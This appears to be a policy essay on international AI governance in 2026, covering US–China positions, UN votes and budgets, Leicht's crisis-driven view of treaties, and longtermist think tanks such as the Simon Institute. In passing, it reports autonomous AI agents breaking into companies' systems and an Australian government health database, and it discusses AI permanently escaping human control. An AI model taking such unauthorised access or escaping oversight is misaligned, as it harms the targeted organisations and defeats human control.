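China has not supported a slowdown. When reporters asked about Dario Amodei's call for one, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. Amodei's essay had asked for both a slower pace and continued limits on chip sales to China, and the reply seems to be at least as much about the chip limits as about the pace. It is therefore unclear how Beijing would respond if an American government proposed equal limits on both countries without the chip controls, which none has done.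 According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Trump called Amodei's appeals part of a "SICK conspiracy".

The two governments have little trust in each other. That same week, after three American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models, China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. This distrust would make a limit on training hard to negotiate even if both governments wanted one, because each would have to open secret facilities to a rival it suspects of theft or containment.

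### Europe, middle powers and developing countries

European Union members generally want the UN to play a larger part. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the Union and 15 other countries, including Canada, Australia, South Korea and Israel, and asked the Panel's members to protect their independence. At the September meeting of the Security Council, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. He also urged states to write common rules within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese report. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) covers the experts at that meeting.

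Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not leave public protection to AI companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)).

Europe has few frontier AI developers, so its governments have less to lose from a limit on frontier AI than the United States or China. This makes a limit easier for them to support, but it also leaves them with little to offer in negotiations.

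Developing countries mostly ask for access to AI and a voice in its rules, but their interests differ, and a vote in late November showed some of the divisions. Russia had introduced a draft resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. It affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and called for wider access to the technology. According to the Russian technology site CNews, the draft also warned against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI.

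EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's account, reports that the committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. China, India, Brazil and Egypt were among those in favour, according to the Russian outlet Nakanune. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan opposed it. Mexico supported the draft but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

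Most of the Western governments that voted no had supported the Panel nine months earlier, so they had not suddenly turned against UN work on AI. Two explanations for their votes are plausible. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the European Union complained that the draft tried to influence another UN process on digital policy before discussions there had properly begun. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, blamed Western resistance to sharing technology.

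Russia was less consistent. Its delegate had told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus and that each state should decide on its own controls. Two months later Russia put a contested text to a vote and won with the support of 41% of UN members.

### Leicht's case that agreement has to wait for a crisis

These positions give some support to a pessimistic argument by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay that appears to date from 2025, argues that states have almost no chance of a meaningful agreement before powerful AI causes serious trouble. Many researchers treat international governance as a coordination problem, in which a clever enough design would satisfy everyone. Leicht thinks that no such design exists, for three reasons:

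1. No great power gains from terms that the others could accept.
2. Governments disagree about how much AI matters.
3. AI, and governments' view of it, changes faster than diplomats can make treaties.

His historical model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. For four years after the First World War, reasonable arguments failed to stop the naval arms race. It ended when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

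#### Do the great powers have anything to gain?

Leicht argues that the United States needs little from other countries on AI. Congress or the states could pass a law to change how companies develop or use it. Washington might want military bases or help with export controls, but it has become unwilling to make even small concessions to allies in return. A plan led by China would fail too, because the United States would suspect any country that joined, and few countries would risk losing access to American chips and models. An agreement would also require both countries to reveal secrets to inspectors.

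Leicht is no more hopeful about middle powers. He thinks their governments care less and know less about AI than the two leading powers they want to restrain, and that those powers may see middle powers' proposals as a way to catch up.

One weakness in this premise is that domestic law cannot protect Americans from an accident in a Chinese laboratory. The United States does need at least a prompt warning from China, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for one. Leicht could fairly reply that he expected this kind of bilateral deal, and that it came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. But the break-in was far from a catastrophe, so narrow deals may need a smaller shock than he supposed.

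A second weakness is that states' interests depend on their beliefs about AI. In the race models, a state that thinks a catastrophe is likely enough gains from restraint even if it loses its lead. Trump's refusal makes sense if AI is almost completely good, but much less sense if Yoshua Bengio was right when he told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent". The premise describes what present governments want, so a change in their beliefs could make it false even if the balance of power stayed the same.

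Middle powers did more in 2026 than Leicht expected. Many of their leaders backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing, and France brought Anthropic and OpenAI into the Paris Call. But Leicht also predicted that they would not change the policy of either leading power, and so far they have not.

#### Do governments agree on how much AI matters?

Leicht's best evidence for the second premise is an American plan that divided the world into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split the members of the European Union between tiers. Most foreign ministries did very little in response. Leicht argues that they would have made threats and counter-offers and held emergency meetings if they had understood the importance of compute.

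In 2026, by contrast, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five mentions four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Security Council had discussed AI before, but in September it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. On the same day Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database, so his government already knew from experience that AI matters.

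Leicht's premise still holds in another form, however, because governments now agree that AI is important but draw opposite conclusions from that. In his September speech to the Assembly, Trump said that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and gave this as a reason not to stifle its growth (Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). Many poorer countries conclude that they need more of it quickly. Leicht wants advocates to raise awareness in more governments, but awareness of AI's power can also make a government race harder. A shared view of the danger would help states reach an agreement.

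Even the experts who addressed the Security Council did not fully agree on the risks. Bengio warned about misuse, concentrated power and loss of control. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, one of the companies OpenAI's agents attacked, said the biggest risk was "asymmetry" in who holds powerful AI. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) also reports his view that narratives based on fear lead to bad decisions. Because the experts differed, a sceptical government can cite a respected speaker to support its position.

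#### Can treaties keep up?

Besides slow diplomacy, the third premise rests on Leicht's expectation that governments will go through several rounds of "waking up" to AI, each of which changes what they want. Negotiators might spend a year on deepfakes and copyright, and then their leaders might decide that the real issue is military power. Those leaders would take over from technical officials and have little reason to honour compromises that others had made for different purposes. Leicht says this happened to the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical law on product safety and almost failed once AI became a major political subject.

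The UN has been slow to act on AI. States promised to create the Scientific Panel in September 2024 and appointed its members almost 17 months later, even though the Panel has no power over anyone. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, says that many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams.

The AI Act still became law, so it shows that changes in governments' priorities can endanger an agreement, not that they make agreement nearly impossible. A technical annex that experts can update would help a treaty keep up with new models. It would do little if a government changed its mind about the treaty's purpose, as the US government did about UN work on AI after 2024.

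Changes of view can also make agreement more likely, as when Amodei came to support a slowdown. Leaders can speed up agreement too. Trump and Xi confirmed the incident channel within days of their officials agreeing to it, though neither government has announced that the channel is open.

Leicht's conclusion fits a broad, binding treaty with inspections well, and nothing in 2026 brought such a treaty close. But the conclusion is too strong for narrow agreements, which states have begun to make without waiting for a disaster.

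### Preparing measures for a crisis

Leicht thinks researchers should prepare for events that would suddenly make governments want to act, such as an AI-assisted attack with a pathogen, the spread of a dangerous system to a rogue state, or an arms race that has become too expensive. He expects leaders to decide what to do at emergency meetings, with hastily assembled advisers and little time to design an institution. He expects them to address only the immediate danger, not AI in general.

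Such meetings need short proposals written in advance. Each should use the language of the officials who would carry it out, and leaders should be able to adopt one part without the rest. For a pathogen attack, one page might commit governments to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, and a separate page might set up joint tests of the AI models the attackers had used. Leicht also wants experts to brief governments that could act as mediators, such as those of Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and India.

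He gives two warnings about his own plan. The Treaty of Versailles also came out of a crisis, and its drafters ignored expert advice in order to punish Germany. His best example of a narrow agreement, the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, had American, Chinese and Russian support but did not last.

The main objection to Leicht's plan is that some harms may be irreversible. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, governments could not hold an emergency summit afterwards to adopt the prepared text. Leicht imagines states reacting when superintelligence spreads to rogue actors, not when it first appears, so his plan assumes that the first developer keeps control.

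Some safeguards, such as secure chips and a full chip registry, also take too long to build during a crisis, and an agreement drafted in advance cannot replace them.

The objection shows that reacting to crises is not enough, but a preventive treaty may be out of reach even if it is necessary. The sensible response is to do the slow technical work now, since it needs no treaty, and to use smaller incidents as opportunities for narrow agreements. Amodei made a similar suggestion to the Security Council, proposing agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Most governments would not have to give up anything they openly seek, and they could agree to the ban before an attack happened.

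### Rules, money and leadership at the UN

Even if the leading powers changed their minds, they would have to rely on institutions that work poorly, partly because of how states make decisions. A strict consensus rule lets one government block a proposal, as in the talks on autonomous weapons, and a General Assembly vote does not bind the states that lose it.

Consensus may also be getting harder to reach on subjects unrelated to AI. At the November session where it approved Russia's draft, the Second Committee put 12 of 13 texts to a recorded vote. The United States voted against a resolution on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran.

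#### Unpaid dues

The UN's members owed a record $1.57 billion to its regular budget at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). António Guterres warned early in 2026 that cash could run out by July. *What will next leader of UN need to get job done*, an AP report in Business Standard, attributes the financial trouble mainly to the billions of dollars the United States owes.

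An accounting rule makes the shortage worse. The UN has to credit unspent money against its members' future bills, even if it could not spend the money because they paid late or not at all. In March 2026 states postponed a decision on suspending the rule.

The United Nations adopted a $3.45 billion budget for 2026 that cuts funding by about 15% and staff by nearly 19%. In the UN's *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*, the budget chief says the UN will abolish 2,900 posts, and the American delegate welcomes a $570 million saving for the United States.

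The present AI bodies cost so little that the cuts alone would not force states to close them, but the cuts still do indirect harm. The Secretariat has to support the Panel and the Dialogue with a shrinking staff, and both come to depend more on voluntary donors, whose influence critics already question. A country such as Zambia may have nobody to pay for its experts to attend. An inspectorate, by contrast, would need a large and reliable income for decades, so states would be unwise to fund one through a budget that its largest debtor can leave short by not paying.

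#### No successor to Guterres

Guterres leaves office on 31 December, and in early December the Security Council had not chosen a successor. The Council recommends a candidate, whom the General Assembly then appoints. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*, an AP report of 4 December, gives the results of the Council's tenth secret poll, held on 30 November:

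| Candidate | For | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina), head of the IAEA | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has more than the nine votes she needs, but a single permanent member could block her. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said that the Council might have to make "contingency plans". The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council cannot agree (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Some diplomats expect one of the under-secretaries-general to act as a caretaker.

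The UN has been late to settle who will be Secretary-General before. The Security Council chose Kurt Waldheim on 21 December 1971, eleven days before he took office. In 1950, when the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the General Assembly extended his time in office by its own vote.

A gap of a few weeks would do little harm to the AI bodies, because the Panel's members serve until February 2029 and two ambassadors are preparing the next Dialogue. The plans that depend on Guterres personally are more at risk, especially the risk framework he proposed in November, because a caretaker would have little authority to press governments for it.

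A new UN Secretary-General is unlikely to do much to bring states to agreement on AI safety. The Secretary-General can arrange a meeting on AI limits but cannot make the US government support them. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, attributes many of the UN's difficulties to rivalry among the major powers and not to its leadership (The National's *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll* (2026)).

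#### Knowledge that companies hold

Three of the four experts who briefed the Security Council in September run AI companies. They were reasonable choices, since their staff know more about frontier systems than most governments do, but their companies also sell the products the Council was discussing. Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem when he said that "labs in San Francisco alone" must not make the most important decisions.

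The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Kratsios told the same meeting, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He was arguing against a global regulator, but his argument supports the Scientific Panel at least as strongly. His government voted against the panel, which cannot demand a company's data.

Public disclosure can take months even when a government is the victim. Delangue said Hugging Face was the first company to publicly disclose an attack by an autonomous agent. The intrusion in Australia had happened earlier, in June, but Albanese did not announce it until late September. A body that relies on public disclosures would have recorded the two incidents in the wrong order.

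This may be the easiest institutional problem to reduce without a treaty. California and the European Union can already require information from companies that operate there, and they could let regulators share some of it confidentially with the Panel. The US federal government might object, but it would not have a vote on those decisions.

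## Think tanks concerned with the long-term future

Companies are not the only outsiders who explain AI to governments. Long-term-oriented think tanks also brief diplomats, comment on draft resolutions and write reports for the UN. They are policy research organisations whose stated priority is the long-term future or the prevention of global catastrophe. Other organisations do similar work for different reasons:

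- A lobby group promotes its members' interests. The International Chamber of Commerce represents businesses, for example, and ICC (2025) proposed changes to the first draft of the resolution on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- An academic centre belongs to a university and mainly does research, though its staff may also advise the UN. Saad, in *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, gave the High-level Advisory Body comments from philosophers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.
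- A UN advisory body has a mandate from the UN and reports to it. A think tank chooses its own staff and subjects.

Think tanks and lobby groups are hard to distinguish sharply because both try to change policy. One difference is that a business lobby answers to the companies that fund it, whereas future generations cannot fund the think tanks that work on their behalf or object to what those think tanks do.

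### Why future people might need advocates

A government that delays a risky technology faces the downsides now, while many of the people it protects are not yet born and cannot vote. Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* quotes a call for institutions that "give political voice to those who will live with the results". *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by the European think tank CFG, similarly argues that decisions in the next few years will affect billions of people for decades, and that few of these decisions are open to democratic debate between countries.

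Nobody can ask future people what they want. It is fairly safe to assume that they would want humanity to survive, but much less clear how long they would want today's governments to delay AI that might cure diseases. The argument from their wishes therefore supports work to prevent extinction better than it supports any particular speed of AI development.

A second reason for such think tanks is that diplomats are short of time and technical staff. At a small mission in Geneva, the same person may cover AI, trade and health. In *Interview with Maxime Stauffer* (Xiao, 2026), Stauffer, co-founder of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, says that only about 2% of the UN system's publications concern science and technology, and that most member states have no tradition of governing advanced technology. This is a reason to train diplomats regardless of one's views on future generations.

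### The Simon Institute in Geneva

Stauffer and Konrad Seifert founded the institute in 2021. They had earlier started a Geneva group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (Stauffer and Seifert, 2021) explains that they put "longterm" in the name partly to keep the organisation from drifting from its values.

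The founders chose to work directly with officials and avoid public campaigns. They cited research, mostly American, which found that an advocate's contacts and knowledge of institutions predict a campaign's success, but its budget does not. They also feared that public pressure would make politicians adopt whatever looked best at that moment. In their words, "public advocacy doesn't create windows of opportunity, it creates windows of implementation". This approach makes sense for an organisation with time to build trust, and the founders expected most of their impact to come five to twenty years later. They admitted that if a catastrophe were very close, they could do little except help more powerful people coordinate.

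The Simon Institute's first major results came from its work with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). UNDRR supports the Sendai Framework, an agreement on reducing disaster risk that states adopted in 2015 and that runs until 2030. People who work on disaster risk had mostly dealt with natural hazards. At UNDRR's request, the institute wrote *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an irreversible collapse of society. The study covers AI and biotechnology and, according to the institute, outlines 30 strategies for governing them. It states that existential risk and technological hazards fall within the Sendai Framework, which gave officials a reason to discuss AI without negotiating a new mandate.

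The second report, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), started from a UN-backed list of 302 hazards. The researchers reviewed the literature, used 254 responses to an expert survey and held two consultations. They identified ten hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe, including pandemics, nuclear weapons and harmful algal blooms. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that could kill at least 10% of the world's population or change humanity's future course.

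AI is not one of them, because the original list does not seem to include AI hazards. Stauffer and colleagues instead named AI and climate change as processes that could create or worsen other hazards. The survey asked experts about the listed hazards, so the finding about AI probably rests more on the literature and the consultations than on the survey. The Simon Institute paid for the literature review and the survey, and two of the report's seven authors worked there. The report discloses both facts, but a diplomat who sees only the UN's name on the cover could easily miss them.

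In 2023 the institute narrowed its work to AI. According to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, it has since given a three-part briefing series for missions in Geneva and courses in English and French for missions in New York. It has also demonstrated AI systems to diplomats, explained compute governance and run workshops to support the negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue. Some of its advice to officials is private.

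The institute's largest known grants come from funders with close ties to effective altruism. By July 2022 it had received $820,000 from the Future Fund and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* records a further grant of $1,461,194 over two years, under the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI.

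### Its recommendations beside resolution 79/325

In 2023 the Simon Institute submitted proposals on AI for the Global Digital Compact. Its paper *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* argued that bias, surveillance and loss of human control over AI have common causes: developers are not accountable enough, and even they cannot explain how their models reach conclusions. The institute therefore asked for measures that would help with all three problems, such as independent audits. It suggested coordinating auditors through a forum like one at the IAEA where nuclear regulators cooperate.

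In April 2024 the institute responded to the first draft of the Compact. *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, a reader's summary of that response, reports that the institute praised the draft for proposing concrete new bodies but found gaps, including its failure to settle where and how states would make decisions about AI.

The table compares these proposals, and others from Xiao's interview, with the August 2025 resolution that set up the Panel and the Dialogue. The Dialogue's themes are taken from a list by CCG, an Indian research centre, and GNI, an international coalition that works on human rights and technology (CCG and GNI, 2026).

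| What the institute wanted | What resolution 79/325 provides | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarships for experts from poorer countries, AI forecasters at the UN (2023) | Capacity-building as a theme of the Dialogue | Topic only |
| A forum to coordinate independent audits (2023) | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI as a theme | Topic only |
| Shared incident reports, rights for whistleblowers (2023) | Neither is a theme | None |
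| Safety standards that are compatible across countries (2023) | Interoperability of governance approaches as a theme | Partial |
| Accountability for powerful models (2023) | Transparency, accountability and human oversight as a theme | Topic only |
| Separate treatment of narrow and advanced AI (2024) | One remit for all non-military AI | None |
| Red lines for unacceptable risks (2024) | No red lines | None |
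| Clarity about where states will make decisions on AI (2024) | A Dialogue that can reach common understandings but not binding rules | Partial |
| Regular scientific assessment of AI (interview) | The Scientific Panel and its annual report | Close |
| A system to verify that developers follow safety rules (interview) | No verification | None |

The close match on scientific assessment is poor evidence of influence, because states had already agreed to create the panel when Stauffer welcomed it in the interview, and the institute's 2023 submission did not propose one. AEI points out that the High-level Advisory Body had recommended both the Panel and the Dialogue.

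The partial matches are also weak evidence of the institute's influence, since many organisations commented on the drafts, including the business lobby ICC and the civil society groups behind ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025). Governments also had their own reasons for the wording. Oweke attributes the resolution's vagueness to a dispute between blocs of states. Showing that the institute changed the text would require an unusual proposal that only the institute had made and that later appeared in a draft, or a negotiator who said where a clause came from.

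The missing matches do not prove failure either. A workshop could help a delegate understand a proposal even if the delegate's government still opposed it. In 2025, the institute also made recommendations on the design of the Panel and the Dialogue, and such advice can affect details that a comparison of broad aims misses.

The evidence of influence is better for the disaster risk work. According to the Simon Institute, the UN's 2023 midterm review of the Sendai Framework refers to the institute's study several times. The institute also analysed the reports governments submitted for the review and found that almost none mentioned technological risk. If so, the subject probably entered the review another way, plausibly through the institute's study. The references show that the study reached the officials who wrote the review, but not that any government changed its policy.

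### How other organisations work

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, makes more use of public pressure. It organised the 2017 conference that produced the Asilomar AI principles, an early set of guidelines for AI. It also lobbies in Washington and Brussels, and it sent recommendations to the organisers of the Paris summit (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Its president, Max Tegmark, publicly criticised the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons. Such criticism would be awkward for an organisation that wanted diplomats to see it as a neutral host.

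The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London also works on extreme risks but mainly advises the British government. A national government can pass laws without other countries' agreement, so its advisers may see results sooner than advisers at the UN, though those laws may not apply to foreign developers.

University researchers can also work to a diplomatic timetable. Morse, Trager and Lall proposed a design for the Scientific Panel, and in 2025 they revised their paper to take account of the first draft of the resolution, published on 19 March (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025)). Negotiators could then compare the proposal with the draft.

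### Unofficial talks between rival states' experts

Experts from rival states can also meet without representing their governments, in what diplomats call track 2 dialogue. They can discuss ideas that an official could not raise without appearing to make an offer. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that in one such dialogue, leading scientists from China and Western countries recommended that states jointly prepare for AI emergencies and set up an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. The present network of safety institutes does part of this, but without China.

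*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at Geneva's Graduate Institute, offers some evidence on when unofficial talks help. They surveyed and interviewed experts, and concluded that near-term cooperation is most feasible on capacity-building, incident reporting and shared definitions of risk. None of these requires revealing sensitive technical details or sharing compute. The experts also ranked military use as the most severe risk, and unofficial talks may be least useful there.

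The survey measures what experts expect, which is weaker evidence than a record of what past dialogues achieved. But it helps explain why talks alone are not enough. Respondents named four main barriers: low political priority, a lack of legal authority, poor technical knowledge and conflicting interests. A meeting of scientists can improve technical knowledge, and perhaps trust, but it cannot give a regulator legal powers or make a government want to slow down.

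Unofficial experts may be most useful when they have worked out the details before a government finds its own reason to act. The American and Chinese plan for an incident channel fits this pattern, since Ruhl had proposed a hotline two years before the governments agreed to one. Ebner and colleagues also recommend that companies send people who build the models to such talks, as well as policy staff.

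### Dependence on a few funders

A few funders can shape the whole field without telling anyone what to write, by choosing organisations that already share their priorities. When several think tanks reach the same conclusion, their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems. In *Akash's Shortform*, the forum commenter Akash claims that AI companies and Open Philanthropy control an extremely large share of the money in AI safety, and thinks that people who criticise the companies give up the chance to work for them. This is one person's impression, but such an incentive to avoid criticism is plausible.

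Relying on a few donors is also financially risky. The Future Fund closed when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders financed it, went bankrupt in November 2022.

In the institute's defence, Open Philanthropy's grant was for general support, so the institute could decide how to spend it. The institute has also made its fundraising history available, according to EA Forum. Disclosure lets readers allow for bias, but an institute still needs to please the same donors next time. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, finds weaknesses in research bodies that depend on governments, universities or industry instead, and suggests an endowment. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would need about $18 million to replace the Open Philanthropy grant of about $730,000 a year. A large foundation could afford that, but it would lose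 the power to stop funding poor work.

### Who speaks for poorer countries

Most of these think tanks are in Europe or the United States, and organisations elsewhere often start from different concerns. In its advice on the Panel, the Global Digital Justice Forum, whose members include groups from India, Latin America and Africa, started from AI's links with economic power, labour and geopolitics. The Manushya Foundation, an Asian human rights group, thought the Panel redundant because UNESCO and ITU already covered the same issues.

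The Simon Institute has paid more attention to poorer countries than this criticism might suggest. It proposed scholarships in 2023, and in 2024 it wanted the Compact to recognise developing countries' contribution to the AI supply chain. Stauffer has also called for development aid rules that would let public lenders finance digital infrastructure. But asking for help on these countries' behalf does not give them a say in what to ask for.

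The institute's recent position, set out in *Global AI Governance Should Distinguish Frontier Safety from Local Deployment Adaptation* (Stauffer, 2026), is that the United States and China should take responsibility for the safety of frontier models while other countries govern how people use AI locally. This division matches where companies develop the models, and it would spare small regulators from duplicating work they cannot do well. But losing control of a model in California or Shanghai could harm people everywhere, and in 2023 the institute wrote that all citizens affected by AI needed a legitimate say. The two positions are compatible only if other countries can still question the safety rules that the United States and China choose, for example through the Global Dialogue.

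### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Bryson (2026) wants the UN to treat AI as a manufactured product whose makers owe due diligence and are legally liable for harm. She asks for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". Her worry is reasonable, because talk of a machine that escapes control can distract from the people who built and sold it. India's representative, Pramod Kumar Mishra, raised a related concern at a UN meeting on disaster risk in 2023, when he asked whether governments wanted to create a fear that AI could destroy the world or to encourage its use.

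The Simon Institute replies that the same measures can address present and future harms. This is partly true. Bryson and the institute both want developers to be accountable, and independent auditors could check for racial bias as well as dangerous abilities. The overlap is smaller for other measures. Counting chips in data centres would not help a worker unfairly dismissed by an algorithm. Diplomats also have limited time, so work on verification leaves them less for labour rights.

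Loss of control has also become a less distant concern. Stauffer and colleagues had already called it a misconception that catastrophic risks are all decades away, and in 2026 AI agents broke into companies and a government health database. Those incidents were far from existential, but they gave the UN a reason to study the problem now, even without special concern for future generations.

### Influence that outsiders cannot measure

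The institute's founders gave themselves two years to show first signs of impact, which they planned to assess through surveys and case studies. Diplomats can report whether a course taught them something, but they cannot easily tell how they would have voted without it. Private advice is even harder for outsiders to assess. It may work because officials can ask basic questions without embarrassment, and publishing every conversation would remove that benefit.

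Secrecy matters more when an adviser also has policy goals. Luma's event notice *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute* describes the institute as respected for its "neutral facilitation" of UN processes, but the institute also makes recommendations to those processes. It can do both if diplomats know when it is facilitating and when it is recommending policy. The institute could publish its teaching materials while keeping individual conversations private. Governments that had not attended could then check whether the courses presented the views of critics such as Bryson fairly.
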